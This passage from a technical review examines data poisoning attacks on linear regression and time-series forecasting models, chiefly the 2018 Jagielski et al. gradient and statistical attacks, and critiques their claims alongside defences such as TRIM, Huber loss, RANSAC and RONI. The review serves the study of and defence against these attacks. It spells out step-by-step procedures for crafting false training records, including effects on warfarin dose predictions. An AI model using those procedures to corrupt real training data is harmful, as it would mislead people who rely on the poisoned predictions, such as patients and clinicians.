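Here d is the number of features and r is the number that the two selections share. The index is 1 for identical selections and near 0 for random ones, which would share about eight features when the top 30 of 114 are selected. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero at a poisoning rate below 5%, or fewer than 16 files added to 300.

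An index near zero means only that the poisoned selection has no more in common with the original than a random one would. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that the attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but the experiment doesn't support that, because it didn't test whether an attacker could force the selection of a particular set of features.

Ridge regression was more robust, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads weight over more features, so each record has less influence on the selection. They also explain that LASSO's reputation for stability gave no protection because selecting few features reduces the effect of random variation between samples, but an attacker pushes all the false records in the same direction.

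Xiao and colleagues call this an availability attack, and the label fits its effect on classification error. They also describe, but didn't test, an integrity attack on feature selection, in which the attacker makes the learner choose features that are easy to fake and later fakes them to get malicious files past the detector. The poisoning itself might barely change the predictions on existing files, and the harm would come only with the later attack. The 2018 definition of integrity doesn't account for that second step.

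### Steering a forecast

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford returned to models that predict numbers in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016). An autoregressive model forecasts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last few values, then uses that forecast as if it were an observed value to compute the next one. In their small example, the weights are 0.5 for the previous day's value and −0.6 for the value from the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

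An attacker who reports Tuesday's value as 3 changes all three forecasts, to 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215. Each falsified value passes through the same chain of sums, so the forecasts are a linear function of the changes, and the attacker can work out the effect of any combination in advance. Alfeld and colleagues have the attacker choose changes δ that minimise

(f(δ) − t)′W(f(δ) − t),

where f(δ) is the list of forecasts, t is the list the attacker would like to see, and W sets how much each day matters. With limits on the changes, this is a standard quadratic problem that ordinary software solves.

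The attacker's limits depend on the setting. Someone who uses hijacked computers to inflate a website's visitor numbers can add only a limited number of visits a day and can't remove real ones. A trader with a stock of a commodity might have a fixed total to spread over several days. The attacker also needs to know the model, which may be easy if its forecasts are linear. In the example, anyone who knows Tuesday's value, the three forecasts and the number of past days the model uses can solve for both weights.

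The attacker cannot produce every combination of forecasts. In the example, the attacker can falsify two past values to influence three forecasts, so choosing two of the forecasts determines the third. If Wednesday's forecast is 1 and Thursday's is 10, Friday's must be 4.4.

The main test used US natural gas prices from 2014 and a model that forecasts the next ten days from the previous five. One simulated attacker wanted upward spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted equal dips. Both gave those two days ten times as much weight as the others, and both could only raise past prices, by a total of at most 0.1. The first attacker produced both spikes almost as well as the model allowed. The second produced the later dip but largely missed the earlier one, because the constraints ruled out a better attack.

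"Integrity" describes the attacker's aim better in this work than in the others. The attacker chooses which forecasts to change and can try to keep the rest unchanged by setting their targets to the original forecasts and giving them high weights. The 2018 formula has no condition for keeping other predictions unchanged. Alfeld and colleagues didn't use this option in the gas experiment. They gave the other eight days low weights and targets of zero, and the forecasts for those days strayed from the target.

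"Poisoning" is a poor name for the attack Alfeld and colleagues describe, because the attacker falsifies the inputs to a trained model whose weights stay fixed. Barreno and colleagues' influence axis classifies attacks by whether they alter training, which this one does not do. Alfeld and colleagues compare it to disguising a spam message to get it past an existing filter. It would become poisoning in the usual sense if the forecaster later re-estimated the weights from the falsified prices, but their calculation doesn't cover that case.

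### Was the 2018 attack the first?

Jagielski and colleagues claim priority several times. They call their study the first systematic one and write that "no poisoning attack has ever been considered in regression settings". They also say that earlier work dealt only with classification, citing Mei and Zhu's 2015 paper among other works.

| Work | Response | What the attacker changes | Measure of success |
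|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Class | Features of added records | Classification error |
| Mei and Zhu, lake data | Number | Responses of existing records | Slope of the line |
| Xiao and colleagues | Class, coded ±1 | Features of added records | Classification error, stability of selection |
| Alfeld and colleagues | Number | Inputs to a trained model | Distance from target forecasts |
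| Jagielski and colleagues | Number | Features and responses of added records | MSE |

The lake experiment contradicts the broad claim, because the attacker corrupts training data to change an ordinary least squares model that predicts a number. The paper's abstract lists linear regression among its three examples. So does the abstract of the technical-report version, which Mei and Zhu (2014) released in November 2014, more than three years before the 2018 paper. Alfeld and colleagues, including Zhu, wrote in 2016 that earlier studies of intelligent adversaries had concentrated on "regression and classification". Jagielski and colleagues also say that all previous attacks began by copying training records and flipping their labels, but Mei and Zhu's attacks don't work that way.

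The narrower claims are better supported. Mei and Zhu attacked a single regression line fitted to 101 points, called their attack goals fictitious but illustrative, and didn't report the attack's effect on prediction error. They proposed checking suspicious records but left defences to future work. None of the four earlier works inserted false records into the training data of a model that predicts numbers and measured the damage on test data. None adjusted a record's features and response together, which Jagielski and colleagues also claim to have done first. On this evidence, Mei and Zhu were the first to poison a linear regression, and Jagielski and colleagues were the first to study availability attacks on it systematically.

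That difference in aim also makes it reasonable that the 2018 paper took its baseline from Xiao and colleagues. Mei and Zhu's solution for the lake data shows how to rewrite existing responses to obtain a chosen slope. It does not help an attacker who can only add a limited number of records and wants the largest possible error.

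## How did the 2018 attack degrade linear regression?

Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker who tries to maximize the model's error by adding a limited number of false records, with every value between 0 and 1. They built two kinds of attack. One uses gradients to improve the false records step by step, as Biggio and colleagues had done against classifiers. The other, called StatP, generates the records from a few summary statistics in a fraction of a second.

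### The attacker's problem

As in the general bilevel problem, the attacker chooses the false records to maximise the damage W after the learner has trained on the clean and false records together. With 100 false houses, each with 275 features and a price, there are 27,600 numbers to choose. Testing each choice means retraining the model, so trying combinations at random would take far too long. With a gradient, the attacker can work out which way to change every number at once.

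Jagielski and colleagues tried two measures of damage. The training objective, from Xiao and colleagues, is the learner's loss, including the penalty, on the clean training records. The validation objective is the plain MSE on a separate set of clean records.

### How the attacker computes the gradient

Take ordinary least squares, with a 1 at the start of each record's features as before. At the learner's minimum,

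Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ′θ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all records, clean and false. This optimality condition must still hold after the attacker changes a false record slightly and the learner retrains. Mei and Zhu had used the same fact to find their direction of attack.

Let A = Σ xᵢxᵢ′, again over all records, and let r = y_c − x_c′θ be the false record's residual under the current, already poisoned fit. The calculation then has four steps:

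1. If the attacker raises the false response by a tiny amount δ, the sum grows by x_cδ. To bring it back to zero, the parameters must change by A⁻¹x_cδ.
2. If the attacker instead raises feature j by δ, the residual r now applies at a slightly different position, which adds rδ to entry j of the sum. The model's prediction for the record also rises by w_jδ, which lowers the residual and subtracts w_jx_cδ. The parameters therefore change by A⁻¹(ru_j − w_jx_c)δ, where u_j has a 1 in the position of feature j and 0 elsewhere.
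3. The attacker works out q, the list of slopes of W with respect to the parameters. For the validation objective with m records, q = (2/m) Σ (f(x) − y)x.
4. The attacker computes v = A⁻¹q. The damage then grows at the rate v′x_c as the response rises, and at the rate rv_j − w_jv′x_c as feature j rises.

Solving for v once therefore gives the slopes for every number in the record. The other three models need only small changes. Ridge regression adds a constant to the diagonal entries of A that belong to the weights, and the elastic net adds a smaller one. LASSO adds nothing, because the slope of its penalty stays constant except where a weight is zero.

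### What the gradient means geometrically

The slopes are easier to interpret if W measures how far the predictions move from those of the clean model. For ordinary least squares, maximising that distance on the training records is equivalent to maximising the training error. If the false records are a small part of the data, A is close to the clean X′X, and v is approximately (2/n)(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ holds the clean parameters. Let f and f₀ be the poisoned and clean predictions for the false record. The slopes become

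- for the response: (2/n)(f − f₀)
- for feature j: (2/n)[−(f − f₀)w_j + r(w_j − w₀_j)], where w₀_j is the clean weight.

Suppose the false record lies above the line and has pulled it upwards. Then f − f₀ is positive, so the attacker raises the response further. The first term in the feature slope moves the record towards positions where the poisoned line is lower, which widens the gap between the record and the line. The second term moves it towards positions where the poisoned line is furthest above the clean one, which reinforces the existing tilt.

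Jagielski and colleagues print a different feature formula, (2/n)(f − f₀)(w₀ − 2w), which does not follow from the preceding line of their derivation. In general, it agrees with the formula above only if the false response lies on the clean line, where an attacker would have no reason to put it. Their explanation in words fits the formula above. The error should not affect their results, because the attack as they describe it uses the full calculation rather than this shortcut.

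### The ascent loop and its starting point

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Copy p training records at random and replace their responses.
2. Train the model on the clean and false records.
3. Take one false record, compute its slopes and move it in the direction that increases the damage. Return any value that has left the range to 0 or 1, then retrain. Do the same for each of the other false records.
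4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass changes the damage by less than 0.00001.

A line search sets the size of each step. Jagielski and colleagues chose the initial step size by testing seven values at a poisoning rate of 20%, and cut it by a quarter whenever a step failed to make progress. To save time, they updated false records in parallel on separate processor cores.

Attacks on classifiers start by flipping the label of each copied record. A numeric response has no single opposite, so Jagielski and colleagues tried two starting rules. Inverse flipping replaces the response y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. A house with a rescaled price of 0.45 gets a false price of 0.55 under the first rule and 1 under the second. They also tried many ways of choosing the initial features, but none was much better than copying random records.

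Inverse flipping barely changes a response near 0.5, so it can leave a false record close to the line, where it does little damage. The attacker can make up for this by adjusting the response along with the features. Suppose the attacker starts with five clean records on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x and copies the one at x = 0.75, whose response is 0.625. Inverse flipping changes the response to 0.375, and boundary flipping changes it to 0. From (0.75, 0.375), the damage grows at a rate of about 0.012 as the record moves right and about 0.018 as it moves down, and it keeps growing in both directions all the way to the corner.

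| Starting record | Values the attacker adjusts | Final record | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---:|
| (0.75, 0.375) | Feature | (1, 0.375) | 0.0066 |
| (0.75, 0.375) | Feature and response | (1, 0) | 0.0264 |
| (0.75, 0) | Feature | (1, 0) | 0.0264 |

In this example, either change to the method quadruples the damage. Using both does no more damage than using one, because the response is already at its minimum of 0.

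The attack has eight versions, which combine two starting rules, two sets of adjustable values and two objectives. The baseline, which Jagielski and colleagues adapted from Xiao and colleagues, uses inverse flipping, adjusts only the features and maximises the training objective. They call whichever version did best on a given model and data set "OptP", so the name covers several attacks. Of the six winning versions they list for ridge regression and LASSO, five used boundary flipping and five adjusted the response. Each objective was used in three.

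### StatP, the statistical attack

StatP uses the finding that effective false records lie near corners, but skips the search:

1. Estimate the mean of each feature and the covariances, which describe how the features vary together.
2. Draw false records from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the model for its prediction at each record, and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further away.

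In the five-record example, step 3 moves every record to x = 0 or x = 1. The clean model predicts 0.25 and 0.75 there, so step 4 produces the false records (0, 1) and (1, 0), the two most damaging choices. With many features, a false record at a corner can do more damage than in this example. If raising each of twenty features from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the prediction, raising all twenty adds 2. The false response must stay between 0 and 1, but the prediction can fall outside that range, so the residual can exceed 1.

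StatP needs only the summary statistics and query access to the model, not the training records, the learning algorithm or its parameters. Its false records match the training data's mean and covariance only before the rounding, although Jagielski and colleagues describe the records as matching both. For example, a feature that varies narrowly around 0.2 becomes 0 in almost every false record.

### The experiments

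Jagielski and colleagues used three public data sets. The health data cover 5,700 patients on warfarin, from whom they selected those whose blood-clotting measure was in the usual target range. The loan data come from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending service, and the response variable is the interest rate. The third set contains house sale prices.

The researchers turned each category, such as a type of roof, into a column of zeros and ones, which gave 167 features for the patients, 89 for the loans and 275 for the houses. They took 1,400 records from each dataset so that the sizes matched, and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. Each training set therefore had about 467 clean records, to which the attacker added about 19 false ones at a poisoning rate of 4% and about 117 at 20%. The results are averages over five runs.

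The highest MSE reported in the 2018 paper is 155.7 times that of the clean model, although the paper does not specify the model or data set. It lists the best improvement over the baseline as a factor of 6.83, for LASSO on the house prices at a poisoning rate of 20%. However, its own figures show a larger improvement at 12%, where the strongest attack's MSE was almost 11 times the baseline's. The table gives test MSEs for several versions of the attack on LASSO.

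| Starting response | Adjusts | Objective | Houses, 12% | Houses, 20% | Loans, 12% | Loans, 20% |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 − y (baseline) | Features | Training | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Rounded | Features | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 1 − y | Both | Training | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Rounded | Both | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 1 − y | Both | Validation | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | – |
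| Rounded | Both | Validation | – | – | 0.030 | 0.038 |

An MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.61, where 1 is the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive house. The baseline's MSE of 0.054 corresponds to about 0.23. Guessing 0.5 for every house would never be off by more than 0.5, so the poisoned model did worse than a constant guess. The strongest attack did no more damage at a 20% poisoning rate than at 12%, so it seems to have reached its maximum effect with about 64 false records.

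The table gives less support to adjusting the response than the paper claims. Jagielski and colleagues say that it plays a large role in making the attacks more effective. On the house prices, however, it made no difference after boundary flipping, and after inverse flipping it slightly lowered the MSE at 20%. The large increase came when the attacker also switched to the validation objective. There is no result for that objective with the responses fixed, so the table can't show whether adjusting them was necessary. (The paper's text also credits the factor of 6.83 to boundary flipping, whereas its tables show that the attack began with inverse flipping.)

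The validation objective probably helped because the house model has 276 coefficients but only about 467 clean training records. A model that flexible can stay fairly accurate on its training records while making large errors on other houses. An attacker who measures damage only on the training records would miss much of that error.

Models that predict loan interest rates were harder to poison. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best attack produced an MSE only about 40% higher than the baseline attack's. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a linear model fits the loan data poorly even without poisoning, so the clean MSE is already high. They suggest that false records do more damage when the genuine records lie close to the line, because the attacker can then place the false records much further from it than the genuine ones.

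### Search or statistics?

OptP usually did more damage than StatP but took far longer. On the house price dataset, OptP took about 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 seconds against LASSO, running on 32-core machines. StatP generated the same number of records in about a tenth of a second. On the loan dataset, OptP took about 160 seconds against LASSO, while StatP took about a hundredth of a second.

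StatP and OptP performed similarly against ridge regression on the health and loan data, and StatP did 11% better against LASSO on the loan data. When Jagielski and colleagues repeated the malware experiment of Xiao and colleagues, StatP beat both OptP and the baseline by 40% against ridge regression. OptP and the baseline did about equally well in this experiment, as expected, because with only two classes both starting rules give the same label and there is no response to tune.

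If OptP's gradient search had found the most damaging records, it could not have done that much less damage than an attack that samples corners at random. The search must have stopped at a local peak, as Biggio and colleagues had warned such searches could. OptP's MSEs therefore show the damage from this particular search, and a better search might do more.

### When the attacker lacks the training data

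All the results so far assume that the gradient attacker has the real training records. Jagielski and colleagues also tested their black-box attacker, who designs the false records using a substitute data set. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, call the label "black-box" a mistake and use "grey-box" instead, because the attacker still knows the learning algorithm. Alina Oprea co-wrote both papers.

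The next table shows the MSE from the transferred attack divided by the MSE from the original one. A value of 1 means that the attack was equally effective without the real data.

| Data | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | 1.092 | 1.301 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | 1.028 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| Houses | 1.779 | 0.479 | 1.034 | 0.886 |

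In most cases the substitute data worked about as well as the real data, so keeping the training records secret would offer little protection. The exceptions are both on the house prices. The transferred attack on ridge regression lost more than half its effect, while the one on LASSO did 78% more damage than the original. Jagielski and colleagues leave such exceptions to future work. The increase of 78% is further evidence that the original search fell well short of the maximum, though the table gives only averages of five runs and no measure of how much the runs varied. (The paper's text says that transfer to LASSO cost OptP 3%. The closest figure in its table, 1.028, is a gain of that size.)

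### The effect on warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues converted the results for the health data into doses because an MSE on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to relate to a patient. The setting is realistic in that researchers use linear regression to predict warfarin doses. *A Review of A Priori Regression Models for Warfarin Maintenance Dose Prediction* (Francis, Lane and colleagues, 2014) tested six such models on 641 patients who had reached a stable dose.

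The clean models predicted a median dose of 30 mg a week, and four fifths of the predictions fell between 15.5 and 52.5 mg. After an OptP attack at a poisoning rate of 20%, the predictions changed as follows:

| Share of patients | Ridge: change of at least | LASSO: change of at least |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
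| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

The paper's text misstates these figures. The original table lists quantiles, which are cut-off points in the ranking of patients by the size of the change in their dose. The attack on LASSO therefore changed the doses of three quarters of patients by at least 93.49%, and those of half the patients by at least 139.31%. The text gives these figures as the average changes for those groups, but the averages must have been higher. The worst-affected tenth had changes of at least about 359%, which the text gives as the largest change in that group. Ridge regression did worse for that tenth, with changes of at least 459.63%.

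A predicted dose can fall by more than 100% only if it becomes negative, so for at least half the patients the poisoned model either more than doubled the dose or recommended an impossible negative one. Fewer false records also caused serious errors. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the paper reports a change of 75.06% for half the patients, which is presumably also a median.

These percentages compare the poisoned predictions with the clean model's predictions, not with the doses the patients needed. The clean predictions were probably quite inaccurate too. The data come from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium. *An Acenocoumarol Dosing Algorithm Using Clinical and Pharmacogenetic Data in Spanish Patients* reports that the consortium's own linear model explained 47% of the variation in dose among the patients used to build it and 43% among others. The experiment also measured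 only predictions. Harm to patients would depend on whether anyone followed the model's advice, and a doctor would easily notice errors this large.

### Limits of the experiments

Like Mei and Zhu's method, the gradient calculation requires a learner with a convex loss. Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks on models without one, such as neural networks, need numerical approximations. Their results cover four linear models on three data sets, with detailed figures mainly for ridge regression and LASSO.

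The attacks can also keep every feature between 0 and 1 and still produce impossible houses. Most of the 275 house features are columns for the options within a category, such as roof type, and a real house has a 1 in exactly one column per category. The gradient attack may give a house 0.3 of one roof type and 0.9 of another. StatP rounds each column separately, so it may give a house two roof types or none. A simple check that every record describes a possible house would reject these records, but the experiments don't show how much damage the attacks could do if they had to pass it.

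The strongest results also assume an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm, can set any response value and controls up to a fifth of the training set. The transfer tests relax the assumption about knowing the training data, and StatP relaxes both assumptions about knowledge, but neither reduces the attacker's control over the false records. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) introduced another black-box attack and applied it to a medical case. Holistic AI's *Gradient-Based Poisoning Attackers* documents ready-made gradient attacks for linear and ridge regression, so carrying one out no longer requires deriving the mathematics.

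Jagielski and colleagues tested only availability attacks and left integrity attacks to future work. Both of their objectives average the error over a general set of records, and they did not test whether an attacker could change one patient's dose without affecting the others.

The attacker in these experiments optimises against a learner that trains on every record without screening. The false records end up far from the clean line because they do the most damage there, and the attacker's objective does not reward keeping them close. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in the same paper, is designed to exploit this distance by fitting the model only to the records with the smallest residuals.

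## How does trimming protect overall accuracy?

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM because they expected the defences available in 2018 to fail against their attacks. Each of those defences assumes something about what bad records do or how genuine records behave.

### The older defences

Huber's loss reduces the influence of large residuals. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964 for estimating an average and extended it to regression in 1973. For a residual r and a threshold k, the loss is r² when |r| ≤ k and 2k|r| − k² otherwise. Past the threshold, a record's pull on the fit stops growing with its residual, so a false response of −1,000 pulls no harder than one whose residual is just over k. This protection relies on bad records having unusually large residuals.

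RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a random sample of the records and counts how many of the other records lie too far from it. If too many do, it rejects the model and draws a new sample. This works if some samples contain few or no bad records.

RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", comes from work on spam filters. It trains the model with and without each record, and discards the record if including it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse. The method is well suited to countering the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, but it assumes each bad record does visible damage by itself.

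Two other methods come with proofs. *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) covers data with many features, of which only k affect the response. For each feature, the method multiplies the feature's value by the response in every record, discards the products with the largest absolute values, and adds up the rest. It keeps the k features with the largest totals and uses those totals as the weights. The proof requires independent features with a mean of zero, equal variances and no heavy tails. House price data doesn't meet these conditions. For example, the columns for the different roof types always add up to 1, so they can't be independent.

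Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, drop the independence assumption. They assume instead that the features, apart from some noise, vary in only a few underlying directions. Their method first finds those directions and then fits a regression within them, using only the n records with the smallest residuals. The average squared gap between the resulting predictions and the true model's is, with high probability, at most a constant times

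σ²(1 + √(1/(1 − α)))²,

where σ measures the noise in the responses. Three of the four researchers behind this method also worked on TRIM, which keeps the trimmed regression and drops the search for directions.

### Why the poison gets past Huber, RANSAC and RONI

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure of all three methods to "inliers", poison records that their attacks create with a distribution similar to that of the genuine data. This is only partly right. The poison records stay within the permitted range, but their responses are far from what the clean model predicts, and without that gap they would do little harm. They look ordinary mainly when the defender compares them with a model that the poison has already distorted.

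In the earlier example with five clean records and two copies of (1, 0), the genuine record at x = 1 has a least-squares residual of 0.41, larger in magnitude than each copy's −0.34. If the defender switches to Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.35, the loss caps the influence of the genuine record but not that of the poisoned copies. The slope falls from −0.045 to −0.075, so the defence makes the fit worse. With a threshold near zero, the line would stay close to the clean one.

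Huber's loss is also weak against unusual features, because capping the residual doesn't limit the leverage. In Rousseeuw's simulation, the Huber line almost coincided with the least-squares line. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that an attacker who can give one record unlimited values can make any of a broad class of convex methods, including Huber's, select the wrong features. Such methods can do very well when the attacker changes only responses.

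RANSAC rarely draws a sample free of poisoned records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random sample of 25 records is clean only about once in 260 draws. The house-price model has 276 coefficients, and a sample large enough to determine them all would almost never be clean.

RONI fails because each of the many poison records causes only a small part of the damage. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean records and 250 copies of (1, 0), removing one copy reduces the mean squared change in the predictions by less than half a percent. A validation sample of 50 records, the size used in the 2018 tests, is too small to measure such a difference reliably. The sample may also contain poison, and a model trained on poison predicts other poison records better.

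### Least trimmed squares

These problems are a reason to find a fit that the bad records can't distort before looking at the residuals. Rousseeuw demonstrated this on wood density measurements, with 20 records and six coefficients, after replacing four of the records with outliers. Only one least-squares residual stood out, and it belonged to a genuine record. The residuals from his median-based estimator made all four outliers easy to spot.

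The same 1984 article introduced least trimmed squares (LTS), the ancestor of TRIM. LTS chooses the line that minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, rather than the sum of all of them. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, sets h to at least half the records but fewer than all of them. A typical choice is three quarters, which according to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) lets the fit withstand outliers in up to 25% of the records. Unlike Huber's loss, LTS gives the records it leaves out no influence on the fit.

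The trimmed fit is hard to compute because which records have the smallest residuals depends on the line, and the line depends on which records the learner uses. The exact solution requires comparing the fits to every subset of size h. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so an exact solution is possible only for small data sets. A training set from the 2018 experiments, with about 467 clean and 117 poison records, has more than 10¹²⁰ subsets of size h.

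In practice, statisticians use approximations. The best known, FAST-LTS, alternates between fitting a line and choosing the records closest to it. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls one such round a C-step. Before 2018, statisticians had also combined LTS with the LASSO penalty. *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024) describes this method as computationally demanding, since every round requires solving a LASSO problem.

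### How TRIM works

TRIM applies the same alternation to the four penalised and unpenalised models in the 2018 experiments. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that trimmed losses come from robust statistics but don't cite Rousseeuw's article. They describe their main contribution as applying trimming to regularised linear regression under attack and showing how well it works.

With n clean and p poison records, the algorithm goes as follows:

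1. Choose n of the n + p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n + p records under this model, and keep the n records with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Fit the model again, using only those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

Neither step can increase the loss. Step 2 replaces the current records with the n that fit the current model best, and the penalty stays the same because the weights haven't changed. Step 3 finds the best model for the new records. There are finitely many subsets, and the loss falls in every round except the last, so the process must end. Jagielski and colleagues found that it took a few dozen rounds at most.

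A small example has two clean records at each of x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x. The attacker adds the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so n = 10, p = 2 and α = 0.2. Suppose the random choice in step 1 leaves out both clean records at x = 1.

| Stage | Records left out | Fitted line | Loss |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Start | Both genuine records at x = 1 | 0.511 − 0.152x | 0.0636 |
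| Round 1 | (0, 1) and one genuine record at x = 1 | 0.325 + 0.2x | 0.0394 |
| Round 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.25 + 0.5x | 0 |

Under the first line, (0, 1) has the largest residual, 0.49. The two genuine records at x = 1 come next, tied at 0.39, while (1, 0) has a residual of −0.36 and stays in. Removing (0, 1) and adding one of the genuine records turns the slope positive. Under the new line, (1, 0) has a residual of −0.525 and every genuine record is within 0.225, so round 2 removes all the poison. A third round would keep the same ten records, so the algorithm stops.

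TRIM can also stop at a bad fit. If the data contain only the five clean records and one poisoned record at (1, 0), and the algorithm starts by leaving out the genuine record at x = 1, the fitted line is y = 0.4 − 0.1x. The omitted record has a residual of 0.45 under this line, which is larger in size than the poisoned record's −0.3, so TRIM keeps the same five records and stops, with a loss of 0.045 and a slope of the wrong sign. The other five possible starts all lead to the clean line.

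Repeating the algorithm from several starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve the problem here. The software package *RobPy* (2024) does this for LTS, but TRIM as published uses one start. FAST-LTS also begins with samples just large enough to determine a line, since a small sample is more likely to be clean. In this example, 10 of the 15 pairs of records contain no poison. This advantage disappears with 276 coefficients, because even the smallest sufficient sample would almost certainly contain poison.

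### The guarantee and its proof

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for the best possible subset of n records, meaning the one whose fit has the lowest loss of all. They assume that α is less than 1, so that most records are clean, but they make no assumption about the distribution of the data or the attacker's method. Let L* be the loss of the clean model on the n clean records. The proof has four steps:

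1. The n clean records are themselves a subset of size n. The best subset therefore has a loss no higher than L*.
2. There are only αn poison records, so at least (1 − α)n records in the best subset are clean.
3. Squared residuals can't be negative. The total for those clean records is therefore at most the total for the whole subset, which is at most nL*.
4. Dividing by (1 − α)n gives the average:

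MSE on the clean records in the best subset ≤ L*/(1 − α).

Poisoned records can enter the best subset only if they fit at least as well as the genuine records they displace. L* is the clean MSE for ordinary least squares, but for the other three models it also includes the penalty, which makes the limit looser.

The factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.25 when α = 0.2, the figure Jagielski and colleagues quote. Their experiments go up to a poisoning rate of 20%, which corresponds to α = 0.25 and a factor of 1.33. The factor reaches 2 when α is 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

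### Where the guarantee stops

The limit applies only to the clean records in the best subset, which may leave out up to αn clean records. Consider ten clean records, eight at x = 0 with a response of 0.5 and two at x = 1 with responses of 0.9 and 1. The line fitted to them is y = 0.5 + 0.45x, with an MSE of 0.0005. The attacker adds two copies of (1, 0), so α is 0.2. The best ten records are now the eight at x = 0 and the two poison records, because the line y = 0.5 − 0.5x fits them all exactly. The guarantee holds because the eight clean records in this subset have no error. But the two clean records at x = 1 have residuals of 0.9 and 1, which raise the MSE on all ten clean records to 0.181, more than 360 times its original value.

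The theorem doesn't establish Jagielski and colleagues' informal conclusion that poisoning can raise the MSE by a factor of at most 1.25. They argue that if α is small, the MSE on the covered records should be close to the MSE on all the clean records, whichever records are missing. That would be reasonable if the missing records were a random sample, but which records are missing depends on the residuals, which the attacker can influence. An attacker with a particular target would want to displace the records that resemble it.

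Liu and colleagues had a similar difficulty finding the directions in which genuine features vary. They proved that no algorithm can reliably find these directions, even in noiseless data, if the attacker can add at least n − m records, where m is the largest number of clean records that would fit into a space with one dimension fewer. The same count explains the example above. The eight records at x = 0 contain no information about the slope, so it depends on the other two, and two poison records are enough to compete with them.

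The theorem also applies only to the best subset, while the algorithm may stop at a worse one, as it did in the six-record example. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that it rarely matters. The theorem doesn't cover test records either, and a model as flexible as the one for house prices can do much worse on those than on its training data.

TRIM must also know p. If the defender in the twelve-record example believes there is only one poison record and keeps eleven records, at least one poison record remains. The best subset then gives a slope of 0.27 instead of 0.5. The first step of the proof also fails, because there aren't eleven clean records to compare with. Overestimating p is safer, but it discards more genuine records, so the limit covers fewer of them. Chen and colleagues observe that practically all robust methods can work with just an upper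 bound on the number of bad records, with some loss of accuracy.

A small prediction error doesn't guarantee the right coefficients. Chen and colleagues analysed an ideal search that tries every subset of n records and every choice of k features. They showed that an attacker can make it select a wrong feature with about 3n/(k + 1) poison records, or about 3% of the number of clean records when there are 100 relevant features. In their construction, the noise is as large as the combined effect of all the features, and swapping one relevant feature for an irrelevant one raises the expected squared error by only about 2%. The attack would therefore mislead mainly people who read the coefficients.

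Trimming and Huber's loss have stronger guarantees under certain assumptions about the features. *RobustLDS* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis that assumes the features have zero mean, equal variances, no correlations and limits on their extreme values. For Huber regression, ignoring minor factors, the error is at most proportional to √(d/m) + √ε, where m is the number of records and ε is the share of bad ones. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

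### The 2018 results

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with Huber's loss, RANSAC, RONI and their own implementation of the method by Chen and colleagues, testing each defence against the OptP attack. They did not include the method by Liu and colleagues.

TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the clean model's for ridge regression and LASSO on all three data sets, except for LASSO on the house prices, where the MSE was 6.42% lower than the clean model's. Trimming may have removed some unusual but genuine houses from that data set, although the paper doesn't investigate this.

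The other defences did much worse, and two of them led to higher errors than using no defence. The next table shows their results for ridge regression on the house price data set and their average running times on that data set. The MSEs for Huber and RONI were calculated by multiplying the undefended model's MSE by the increases that the paper reports.

| Defence | MSE relative to the clean model | Running time (seconds) |
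|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.2 | – |
| Huber's loss | about 198 | 7.86 |
| RONI | about 71 | 15.69 |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 0.33 |
| TRIM | at most 1.01 | 0.02 |

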